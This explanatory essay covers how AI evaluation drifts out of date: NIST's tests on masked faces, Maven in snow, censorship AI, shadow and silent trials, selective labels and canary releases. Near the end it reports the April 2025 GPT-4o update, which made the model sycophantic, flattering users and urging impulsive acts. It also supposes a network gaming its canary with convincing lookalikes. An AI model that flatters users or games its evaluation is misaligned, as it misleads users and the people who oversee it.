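In 2020 the inputs to face recognition changed within a few weeks, when much of the world began to wear masks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already ran a standing test of face-matching algorithms. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic on photographs of about a million people. Each algorithm compared a portrait from an immigration application with a picture taken at a US border crossing. The researchers then used software to draw masks on the border pictures and repeated the comparison, so only the masks differed between the two tests.

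They set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly accepted one impostor in 100,000 without masks. They then counted how often it failed to match two pictures of the same person. The most accurate algorithms missed about 0.3 percent of people without masks and about 5 percent with the masks that covered most of the face. Some others went from missing fewer than 1 percent to missing between 20 and 50 percent. A mask with typical nose coverage made the median algorithm miss about 25 times as often.

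The old score was a poor guide to the new one, as three of the algorithms show. The masks in this test were light blue and as wide as the face, and they covered the nose to a typical height.

| Developer | Missed without masks | Missed with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.39% | 2.4% |
| Dahua | 0.38% | 17.8% |
| Anke | 0.62% | 32.1% |

On the original pictures Deepglint's and Dahua's algorithms were practically equal. With masks, Dahua's missed more than seven times as many people.

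A frozen set of unmasked faces would have shown no decline, because the same software gives the same answers on the same pictures. False alerts would not have warned a police force either. Ngan and colleagues found that masks on the newer photograph usually lowered the false match rate somewhat. Officers would have received fewer alerts, both correct and false, much as they would in a quiet month.

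The tests probably understate the problem for street cameras. The people in the photographs were cooperating and mostly faced the camera, and each algorithm compared one pair at a time instead of searching a list. Software drew the masks in plain colours and fitted them to each face, while real masks have patterns and slip down.

By November NIST had results for 65 newer algorithms. In Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, their median miss rate with masks was about a quarter lower than that of pre-pandemic algorithms, and a few developers had cut theirs by as much as a factor of ten. Even in the best cases, masks raised the miss rate from 0.3–0.5 percent to 2.4–5 percent. The masked rate was roughly what the best algorithms had achieved on bare faces in mid-2017.

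The November tests also revealed a fault that the July tests could not have found. When both photographs showed a masked face, most algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold. A network that had wrongly accepted one stranger in 100,000 might accept one in 1,000. This is a risk for any system that stores its own matches. If the camera software saved masked street pictures as examples of a wanted man, it could start to mistake many masked strangers for him. Curators who had refreshed their set by adding masks only to the street pictures would have missed the fault.

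### Tanks in snow

Military systems move between climates, so their inputs can change faster than those of a city system. Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to find objects such as vehicles in satellite and other images. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes how, at an army base in North Carolina in the summer of 2020, an AI program picked out a decommissioned tank, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

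Good performance in a North Carolina summer is weak evidence that a system will work in a Ukrainian winter. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven closer to 60 percent, but that Maven's figure drops to 30 percent in snow. Snow may make tanks harder for people to identify too, so we would need the soldiers' score on the same snowy images to know how much of the drop is due to the software. The figures also date from around 2024, and the software may have improved since then.

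An average score can hide poor performance in one condition. Suppose a system identifies 60 percent of tanks on bare ground and 30 percent in snow, and 5 percent of the images in its frozen reference set show snow. It scores 58.5 percent on that set. If the army then sends it to a front where 80 percent of the images show snow, it will identify 36 percent of the tanks there, but its score on the reference set will still be 58.5 percent.

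### The digital dictator's dilemma

Mask-wearing in 2020 had nothing to do with NIST's benchmark, and snow falls whether or not a system is looking for tanks, but people who know that a system is watching them may change their behaviour because of it. The political scientist Eddie Yang has studied how this affects automated censorship. The abstract of his paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), calls the problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". People who fear punishment keep their opinions to themselves, so the more a government represses them, the less its AI can learn from what they write.

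Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* describes how Yang collected 10 million Chinese social media posts from the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it. He also obtained a Chinese social media company's censorship model, which let him determine which posts the company would block. He then simulated users hiding or falsifying more and more of their views, and measured how well an AI trained on the resulting posts could still identify what to censor.

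An AI trained on censored posts became less accurate as repression increased. Its accuracy fell furthest in a simulated crisis, when people stopped hiding what they thought and used language missing from its training data. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) reports that adding more posts of the same kind made almost no difference. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where the Chinese government could not delete anything, helped considerably. Even so, Pluralistic adds, the AI remained far less accurate than one trained on uncensored posts. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) concludes that new algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem.

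A reference set of posts from quiet years would lack examples of a crisis, just as the training data does. The censors could see a high score every week until a crisis came, when they most needed the system to work. In November 2022 Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and no collection of forbidden phrases could have tested whether a filter would catch that. Law (2026) points out in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that users also keep inventing puns and sound-alike words. Human censors therefore still make the final judgment in ambiguous cases.

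Yang's experiment has limits. It simulated the repression and took its right answers from a company's censorship model, so it measured agreement with a censor rather than knowledge of what people believe. The people who wrote the original posts had also lived under censorship for decades, and may have been guarded even when nobody was deleting posts about the virus. One commenter on Farrell's article doubted that people reveal their true opinions in a crisis. Another thought China's rulers could keep relying on informants and local officials, as they did before social media.

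An older form of the dilemma, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe set out in 1998, holds that repression makes rulers less secure because it hides discontent from them. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turn this into a mathematical model. Let p be the prior chance that a ruler is popular, and q the chance that an unpopular ruler nevertheless sees public support because people are afraid. A ruler who sees support is then really popular with probability

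p / (p + (1 − p)·q).

If p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, public support raises the probability to 87 percent. If repression pushes q up to 0.9, public support raises the probability only to 43 percent, so the ruler learns almost nothing from a cheering crowd.

But repression also makes it easier to send out the security forces. In the model, a very repressive ruler sends them out whatever people say and stays in power. A moderately repressive ruler, who believes the applause is genuine, risks losing power unexpectedly. A government can therefore survive with poor information about its people, but it may use force against threats that don't exist. This weakens the claim that bad data will bring such governments down, though it doesn't make their predictions more accurate.

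There is also evidence that surveillance AI works for the governments that buy it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2021) studied China's face-recognition industry and its government contracts. According to co-author David Yang's summary, local unrest led governments to demand more AI for public security, and greater investment in it reduced later unrest. This is compatible with Eddie Yang's findings because the two studies concern different tasks. As Anastasopoulos and Lian argue, AI is good at confirming the identity of someone already on file but much less reliable at picking out "risky" people among millions whom the state has no particular reason to suspect.

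A man who hides his opinions still has the same face and fingerprints, so curators can refresh a police force's face set with new photographs of people whose identity the force has established. But for a set that tests predictions of dissent, new labels taken from what people say would be as unreliable as the old ones.

### A frozen core and fresh samples

The usual remedy for an ageing set is to keep it as a core and add a fresh sample each period. NIST did this in its mask tests, where Ngan and colleagues ran every algorithm submitted after the start of the pandemic on both the unmasked and the masked photographs. The results showed whether a developer's algorithms had become less accurate on unmasked faces and how accurate they were on masked ones.

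How often a force needs a fresh sample depends on how fast conditions change. Alibaba's sports assistant lost 13 points of accuracy in eight weeks, so a yearly sample would have been far too late. The camera force might label 200 pairs a month, which is enough to detect a ten-point fall in accuracy but far too few to detect a one-point fall. Since nobody knows the names of most passers-by, the force could ask volunteers to walk past the cameras in their ordinary clothes, and keep their faces out of the training log.

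When curators replace part of the core, they need a way to compare scores on the old and new sets. Exam boards have the same problem when they write a new paper each year, and some repeat a number of questions so they can tell whether scores fell because the pupils were weaker or the questions were harder. Suppose the network scored 95 percent on last year's 2,000 pairs, and this year's version scores 91 percent on a new set that includes 500 of the old pairs. If both versions got 94 percent of those 500 right, the new pairs are probably harder. If the score on those 500 fell from 94 to 90 percent, the network has probably got worse. With 500 pairs, each of these scores could be off by about two points, so the curators shouldn't read much into a smaller change.

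Engineers can also run one network on both complete sets. If it scores 95 percent on the old set and 91 on the new one, they might add four points to later scores on the new set to put them on the old scale. This assumes that the new cases lower every network's score by the same amount, which can be badly wrong. In NIST's results, masks lowered the score of Deepglint's algorithm by about 2 points and Dahua's by about 17. The conversion is reasonable when the curators replace old pictures with similar ones, but after a change like the arrival of masks, they should report separate scores.

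Each version of the set and every score should carry a date. From "95 percent on the March 2026 set", a later reader can work out which conditions the network was tested under, especially if the curators also recorded the season, the cameras and the share of covered faces. The curators should keep the old versions, because engineers may want to run a new network on them years later.

Curators also need rules for retiring cases, and should write them before they see how the network does. They can reasonably retire a picture because the street lamps in it no longer exist anywhere in the city, but not because the network keeps failing on it. Suppose the network fails on 100 of 2,000 pairs, and the curators remove 60 pairs, 40 of them failures. The score rises from 95 to 96.9 percent with no change in the network. If the curators publish the score with and without the retired cases at each changeover,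 outsiders can see how much of a rise came from the removals. The retired cases should go into an archive that engineers still run once or twice a year, because winter will return and people may wear masks again.

### When the frozen score is 95 percent and the fresh score is 85

Suppose the network has scored 95 percent on the frozen set all year, but in December it gets only 170 of 200 fresh pairs right, or 85 percent. Chance is a poor explanation for the drop, because if the true rate were 95 percent and the pairs were independent, a result this bad would occur less than once in a million samples. If the network had instead gotten 17 of 20 pairs right, a result that bad would occur about once in 13 samples, and the engineers should label more pairs before doing anything else.

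They can then compare groups. Perhaps the network gets 98 percent of day pairs and 78 percent of night pairs right in both sets, but night pairs make up 15 percent of the frozen set and 65 percent of the fresh one. That difference in mix is enough to produce overall scores of 95 percent on the frozen set and 85 percent on the fresh one. If the streets are that dark in December, the reweighted score is the true one, and the force should improve the network at night or rely on it less after sunset. If the volunteers just happened to walk mostly in the evening, the fresh sample contains too many night pairs.

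Or the fresh pictures may show something new. If a quarter of them show masked faces, the network could get 95 percent of the others right but only 55 percent of the masked ones. The network then has to be trained on masked faces, and the curators have to add some to the core. Restoring last month's version would not help, because it had not learned to recognise masked faces either.

The labels could also be wrong. Tired labellers may have made mistakes, or marked the network wrong for following a wanted list that changed on Monday. A second group of people can judge the 30 failures without seeing the network's answers or the first group's. If they agree with the network's answer on 20 of them, and the labels are correct for the pairs it seemed to get right, then its score on the fresh sample is really about 95 percent and the engineers should leave the network alone.

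The most worrying possibility is that weekly retraining has damaged the network in a way the frozen set can't detect, either because its cases have leaked or because they never covered the lost skill. Engineers can test this by running the stored first version on the same 200 pairs. If it also scores about 85 percent, the world has probably changed or the new pairs are harder. If it scores 95 percent, the retraining has done harm, and the engineers should look for the week when the two versions began to diverge.

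### Who chooses the fresh cases

Curators of a frozen set choose its cases once, but every refresh lets someone choose again, and that person can make the system look better or worse than it is. A police chief who wants a good figure can take the sample in a sunny week. Similarly, Anastasopoulos and Lian write that officials in authoritarian states may underreport incidents when their superiors ask for stability and exaggerate threats when they ask for vigilance. The people under surveillance can also influence the sample. Law suggests that Chinese users of Western platforms avoid the coded words common inside China so that censors have fewer examples to learn from.

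The system's log of matches is a free and always current source of fresh cases, but it omits everyone the network failed to match. If masks make the network miss half of the wanted people who walk past, a sample of logged matches will show no increase in misses, however carefully people label it.

Predictive policing shows how a log can mislead in this way. Pluralistic recounts how Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave records of drug arrests in Oakland, California, to PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen. It directed police to a largely Black, working-class neighbourhood, although a national survey of drug use indicated that people used drugs all over the city. When the researchers simulated the arrests that would follow and fed them back in, the program recommended the neighbourhood more strongly. If its makers had tested it on those new arrests, it would have seemed to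 work well. The survey revealed the error because it did not depend on where the police had looked.

Officials can also deliberately write false answers into a log. During the pandemic, China's health-code system gave each person a colour that decided whether they could travel. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that in 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anyone who later built a reference set from the system's records would have labelled those depositors a danger to public health.

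A fixed rule for drawing the sample, such as one face in every 100,000 from every camera, removes much of the choice. But somebody still has to decide which faces are too blurred to label, and those are often the ones on which the network has begun to fail.

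## Shadow testing

In a shadow test, software copies each frame of live video to both the current network and the candidate, and logs the candidate's alerts instead of sending them to officers. The test covers every face that passes the cameras, while a fresh reference sample might cover a few hundred faces a month.

The candidate must have no way to affect what happens on the street. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with a driving mode for this purpose, in which the sensors and computers run but have no electronic connection to the car's controls. A camera candidate likewise needs to have no connection to the officers' phones. Its matches also have to stay out of the weekly training log, or its successor would be trained partly on the output of an unapproved network.

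Engineers can immediately compare the candidate's log with the incumbent's output for every face. They can also compare it with decisions by people who haven't seen the candidate's output. Later outcomes, such as a fingerprint check after an arrest, are the best evidence, but they can take weeks to arrive and exist for only a few of the people in the video.

### What live inputs add and what they cost

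Unlike a frozen set, a shadow test includes current conditions, such as today's weather and clothing or a camera lens scratched last month. It also puts the software under real load. A network that does well on stored pictures may process live images too slowly when a crowd leaves a stadium, and an alert that arrives ten minutes late is useless. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart drugs, recommends using this phase to measure delays, missing data and how often a model receives data from patients it wasn't built for.

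Running two networks on every camera roughly doubles the computing needed for recognition. The force could shadow-test on one camera in ten instead, but it would need ten times as long to see the same number of wanted people. In a weekly cycle, even one week in shadow means that the next candidate is ready before the first goes into service, so the cameras always run a network at least a week out of date.

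### Reviewing only the disagreements

People can't check a million faces a day, so they usually review only the cases where the two versions disagree. Suppose a million people pass the cameras in a day, and 100 of them are wanted. Each version sends 190 alerts, and 150 of these concern the same people, which leaves 80 disagreements. If three reviewers each spend a minute on every disagreement, the work takes four hours a day in total.

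Reviewing the disagreements can show which network is better, but not how good either one is. If both networks miss the same wanted people, no reviewer sees those cases, and the same 80 disagreements would appear whether the networks had both missed four people or 400. Shared errors are likely here because the candidate was trained on the incumbent's matches.

Disagreement between two systems is more informative when they have less in common. *Arguing Machines* (2017) paired the first version of Tesla's Autopilot with a separately built neural network trained on recorded driving, and tested whether disagreement between them over a short period could predict when control of the car would pass back to the driver. A police force could run a face recogniser from another supplier beside its own two versions, although all three might still fail on the same blurred pictures.

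Wanted people are so rare that random checks of the faces neither network flagged would hardly ever find someone both had missed. The force would learn more by putting volunteers on a dummy wanted list and asking them to walk past the cameras, because it would then know which people both networks should have flagged.

### Silent trials in hospitals

The best-documented shadow tests are in medicine, where researchers call them silent trials. An AI model makes predictions about current patients, but the staff treating them don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, to predict whether a kidney was obstructed and would need surgery or would recover without it. A reliable prediction could spare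 some children tests that involve needles, catheters and radiation.

The researchers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and tested the model on a random fifth of them. Its AUROC was 0.90, meaning it had a 90 percent chance of scoring a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Guessing would give 0.5. At the chosen threshold, the model identified 92 percent of obstructed kidneys and cleared 69 percent of unobstructed ones.

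From August to December 2020, the model ran silently on 523 new scans from 150 children. Its AUROC fell to 0.50, and it labelled every kidney as obstructed. In clinical use, it would have recommended surgery for every child.

The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, so the researchers first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney. The AUROC rose only to 0.51. They then found that the original images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When they converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC of the image-only version rose to 0.84. A person would hardly notice the difference between the formats. The model would have kept scoring about 0.90 on a frozen reference set made from the original JPEGs while being useless in the clinic.

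The AUROC of 0.84 came from the same children whose scans had led the researchers to the fault, so they needed new patients to confirm the repair. They retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 children, where the AUROC was 0.92. The model caught 99 percent of obstructed kidneys but wrongly flagged nearly half of the others. The silent trials helped the researchers find and fix a serious fault, but they did not show that using the model would improve children's care.

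The outcome measure also has a weakness. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, but Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on surgeons' judgement and families' preferences. If a surgeon operated on a kidney that would have recovered, a prediction of obstruction still counted as correct.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a more recent silent test, which ran software on chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Radiologists could not see its output, and researchers reviewed the results afterwards. Because the software had no effect on patients, the hospital's governance teams could approve the test as an evaluation of an existing service.

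In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of medical AI after the development stage, including silent trials. They searched four databases up to the end of February 2026 and found only 18 studies that met their criteria, mostly from rich countries and weighted towards radiology. Models that had done well on past data often did worse on new patients or in other hospitals. But Schinkel and colleagues (2023) followed a model for blood tests in real time while hiding its output from doctors, and its performance stayed stable as conditions changed.

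The review also reports a survey of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), which found that researchers name and report these trials in different ways and have no formal guidance on how to run them. Hospitals offer good examples of faults that a shadow test can catch, but they have no agreed standard that a police force could copy.

### Driving software in customers' cars

Carmakers can run shadow tests on a much larger scale. According to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tesla was the first company to propose using shadow mode in mass-produced cars to select useful data. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how Tesla trains a network on an initial dataset and runs it in shadow mode in customers' cars, where other software looks for likely mistakes and collects data from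 those moments. Engineers then retrain the network, test it and return it to shadow mode.

Engineers can compare the software's decisions with the human driver's for every moment of the drive. If the driver brakes when the software would have carried on, one of them may have made a mistake, and engineers can look at the recording to find out which.

The comparison becomes less useful as time passes. Suppose the software would have changed lanes, but the driver stayed in the same lane. Every later picture comes from the lane the software would have left, so engineers can't see how it would have handled traffic in the other. Shadow testing therefore works much better for single decisions than for a long series in which each decision affects the next. This is less of a problem for face matching, since recognising somebody doesn't move the camera, but what anyone can learn about the match still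 depends on whether an officer stops that person.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose officers check the identity of everyone the incumbent flags. On the day with a million passers-by, the force would know this:

| Incumbent | Candidate | People | Wanted | Not wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Alert | 150 | 80 | 70 |
| Alert | No alert | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| No alert | Alert | 40 | Unknown | Unknown |
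| No alert | No alert | 999,770 | Unknown | Unknown |

The candidate would have sent officers after 40 people who were not stopped. Reviewers can compare their pictures with the wanted photographs, but trained people make mistakes at this too. Fingerprints would settle the matter, but nobody took them before these people left.

Among the people whom officers checked, 80 of the candidate's 150 alerts were right (53 percent), compared with 90 of the incumbent's 190 (47 percent). The candidate looks better, but this comparison leaves out its 40 new alerts. Including them, between 42 and 63 percent of its alerts would be right, depending on how many of the 40 were correct. The candidate is at least as accurate as the incumbent only if 10 or more of those 40 people are wanted, which engineers can't tell from the table.

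The share of wanted people found is misleading in the opposite direction. Of the 100 wanted people who passed, the incumbent found 90 and missed ten. Officers identified only those 90, all through the incumbent's alerts, so the incumbent seems to have found 100 percent and the candidate 89 percent. The candidate may have found some of the ten that the incumbent missed.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them, so the known outcomes don't come from a random sample of defendants. Medicine has an older version, verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work on it from 1983.

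Estimating the missing outcomes from people who look similar in the data can give wrong answers. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that something missing from the records may have influenced both the decision and the outcome. For example, a judge may have jailed one defendant because of a threat made in the courtroom, while releasing another with an identical file.

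### Partial remedies

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 while the strict one releases 70. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 20 that the algorithm rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. The lenient judge released the remaining 70, so the researchers know whether each of them came back to court. If seven failed to return, compared with ten of the 70 whom the strict judge released, the algorithm made better choices at the same release rate.

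The comparison is fair only if defendants are assigned to judges largely at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that Lakkaraju and colleagues, and Kleinberg and colleagues in a 2018 study, applied the method to bail records and found that algorithms could do better than some judges.

Contraction can't show what would have happened to the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. The force using the cameras has the same problem with its 40 new alerts. If one shift of officers checks nearly every alert and another checks only half, engineers can test whether the candidate would have chosen a better half to check, but they learn nothing about people whom no shift checked.

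De-Arteaga and colleagues address such cases in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). Many statistical corrections assume that everyone has some chance of entering the labelled data, but people whom experts always treat the same way may never enter it. They therefore treat the experts' agreement as the correct answer. If several officers independently decide that a passer-by isn't the wanted man, engineers record a non-match. This fills many of the gaps with little extra work, but any mistake that all the officers share becomes part of the test.

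Engineers can also report a range instead of a single number, as with the 42 to 63 percent above. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only ranges when the decision-maker saw something that the algorithm did not. To give an exact figure, it has to assume that selection depended only on the recorded data and randomness, and that everyone had a real chance of being selected.

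Random identity checks would meet those conditions, but officers would have to stop roughly 100,000 people to find one wanted person the incumbent had missed, since it missed ten among the about one million people it didn't flag. Checking the candidate's 40 new alerts would be far quicker, but officers would then be acting on its output, so the test would no longer be a shadow test.

Newer methods use the available data more efficiently. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who tested them on criminal justice data. He says the basic difficulty is evaluating a new system with data collected under the system it would replace.

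### Reactions that a silent system cannot cause

A shadow test also can't show how people will react to the candidate, because its alerts go only into a log. Officers who receive twice as many alerts may rush their checks, and officers who have come to trust the software may stop comparing the photographs for themselves. People on the wanted list may learn which stations to avoid.

Running the candidate silently keeps it from affecting the outcomes used to judge it. El Arab and colleagues describe work by Kim and colleagues (2025) on how a successful medical model can appear to get worse after release. If the model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and the staff prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. During a silent trial, the staff never receive the warning, so it can't change the patient's treatment. This gives researchers a cleaner measure of the model's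 predictions, but they have to let it influence care to find out whether its warnings help anyone.

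## Canary deployment

In a canary deployment, unlike a shadow test, officers act on the candidate's alerts from a small share of the cameras. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, trace the name to the physiologist John Scott Haldane, who proposed in 1913 that miners take a caged canary underground to detect dangerous gases. Like the canary, the people who encounter the new version first bear the risk on behalf of everyone else.

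### How a canary runs

The force first draws the canary cameras at random. If engineers handpicked the newest ones, the candidate would get sharper pictures than the incumbent and look better than it is. The force then draws a control group from the remaining cameras, and this group keeps running the incumbent. Because the two groups run at the same time, they have the same weather and much the same crowds. Comparing the candidate with last week's results would be simpler, but a football final or heavy snow this week would change the number of stops under either version.

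Before the canary starts, engineers choose what to measure, such as how long alerts take to arrive and what share of them are correct. More measurements can make the verdict worse. If any failed check blocks a release, and each of 20 independent checks has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the canary will reject 64 percent of harmless candidates. Davidovič and Beyer advise using a few measurements that are stable when a system is healthy and change sharply when it isn't.

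The canary then has to run long enough for faults to appear. A crash may take seconds and a memory leak hours, while a complaint from someone officers wrongly detained may take weeks. If the results are good, the force expands the candidate in stages, perhaps from 2 percent of cameras to 10, then 50, then all of them, waiting and comparing again each time. If the results are bad at any stage, the force stops and restores the incumbent. Engineers should set the limits for this decision in advance, because it is easy to explain away a bad result after months of work on a new version.

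### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable when engineers check the results repeatedly so that they can stop a bad version early. At the 5 percent level, the test gives a false alarm in 5 percent of comparisons between identical versions, provided that engineers run it once, on a sample whose size they fixed beforehand. The measured difference fluctuates by chance as data come in, so each additional check is another chance to find it beyond the limit. Five evenly spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate to about 14 percent, and ten raise it to about 19 percent.

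*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix often did this. The researchers simulated 100 canaries with no difference between the versions and ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two ordinary tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the runs. Their sequential test, which allows continuous checking, raised none.

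The sequential test compares whole distributions. For each version, engineers plot the share of observations that are no larger than x, such as the share of alerts that arrive within x seconds. The test draws a band around each curve and reports a difference when the two bands separate at any point. If engineers look only once, after n observations, a band that contains the whole true curve with probability 1 − α needs a half-width of

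√(ln(2/α) / (2n)).

Lindon and colleagues use a wider band, which the statisticians Howard and Ramdas derived:

0.85 · √((ln ln(e·n) + 0.8·ln(1612/α)) / n).

With probability 1 − α, this band contains the true curve at every sample size, so engineers can check the results after each observation and stop at any time. With 1,000 observations and α = 0.05, its half-width is 8.7 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a band that is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. Both widths shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so continuous checking needs about four times as many observations for the same precision.

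Comparing whole curves also reveals damage that an average can miss. At Netflix, which measures how long viewers wait after they press play, a new version might leave the average wait unchanged while a few viewers wait much longer. Lindon and colleagues point out that extra delay matters most to people whose connections are already slow. On the cameras, alerts could average two seconds even though some arrive ten minutes late. The test needs a lot of data to detect a small share of extreme cases. If the candidate pushes an extra 1 percent of observations past some limit, each group needs about 330,000 observations before the bands separate.

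Netflix has enough viewers to collect data at that rate. In one real canary, the test detected longer waits after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. The company's earlier method would have taken half an hour or more. Lindon and colleagues also added a rule that ends the canary once the test can rule out any difference larger than a tolerance the engineers chose. Without this rule, a test of two equally good versions could run forever.

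### Early services at Google and Microsoft

By 2018 Google was running canary comparisons on hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A release tool set up the canary and control groups. A central service then compared them over at least five minutes and normally returned only "pass" or "fail". Davidovič and Beyer estimated that the service had prevented hundreds of serious outages, although they found it very hard to measure what would have happened without it.

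The service reduced false alarms by learning which differences were normal during a release. If a team kept retrying a release with a dangerous fault, the service would eventually learn to accept the fault. This is a particular risk for a self-maintaining system, whose software might resubmit a rejected candidate every hour until it passed. Some users also ignored a failed canary and released a broken version.

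Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, released changes in a fixed order, through staging, canary and pilot environments, then regions with light traffic, then busier ones. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng et al., 2020) describes the monitoring system of the same name that watched these releases. With more than 300 releases a day, engineers often could not tell which one had caused a failure. Gandalf compared the time and place of each fault with those of each release, checking the hour before and after a deployment for sudden faults and a 30-day window for slow ones. In one case it traced crashes to a network update that had reached the machines 24 to 72 hours earlier, so a one-day canary would have passed the update.

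In eight months of 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on the machines that host customers' programs. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, was 92.4 percent. Li and colleagues also report 100 percent recall, by which they mean that no bad release caused a high-impact outage. Recall normally means the share of real faults that a monitor catches, and smaller faults may have got through.

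For the services that manage the cloud, the Gandalf paper reports 94.9 percent precision and 99.8 percent recall over more than 1,200 regional deployments. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 faults, which is a recall of about 95 percent by the usual definition. The reported 99.8 percent matches the share of all deployments in which Gandalf missed no fault, and most deployments had no fault to miss. A recall of 95 percent is still good, but Gandalf had the advantage that a crashing server, unlike a wrongful stop, usually leaves an error in a log.

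### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bad version can also pass a canary deployment because the canary measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed. The update combined several training changes, including fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

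OpenAI's offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The company then gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy, which no test in the release process measured. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the update.

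The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours, so some users had the faulty version for about five days.

A larger live comparison would probably have given the same wrong answer with more statistical confidence, because the new reward trained the model to win users' approval and the comparison measured that same approval. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The camera force could make the same mistake if it trained the network on matches that officers accept and then judged the canary by how many matches they accept. A network that learned to send convincing lookalikes would pass. The canary needs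 a measure that the training does not reward, such as fingerprint checks on a random sample of the people officers detain.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over testers' concerns even when the live comparison looks good.

Anthropic had similar trouble a year later with Claude Code, its programming agent. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes. Anthropic had reduced the agent's default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that made it forget earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for over an hour, and told it to write shorter answers. The last change had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop in performance. The changes reached different users on different dates, so at first the complaints were hard to tell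 from ordinary variation.

Anthropic's employees were also a poor test population for the bug, because they were running an unrelated experiment that made it harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed its reasoning hid it in most sessions. The company promised that more employees would use exactly the public version, and that changes that might reduce quality would have longer waiting periods and gradual releases. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a similar episode that the company had reported in 2025, when three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded its models' answers.

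### The outages of November 2026

Over six days in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's services, US air traffic, several large banks and the classified internal network of the National Security Agency. One explanation, reported by McAfee (2026) in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, is that AI models were finding security flaws so quickly that organisations were under pressure to rush out fixes, some of which broke other things. If so, the organisations may have skipped the staged release that would have limited the damage.

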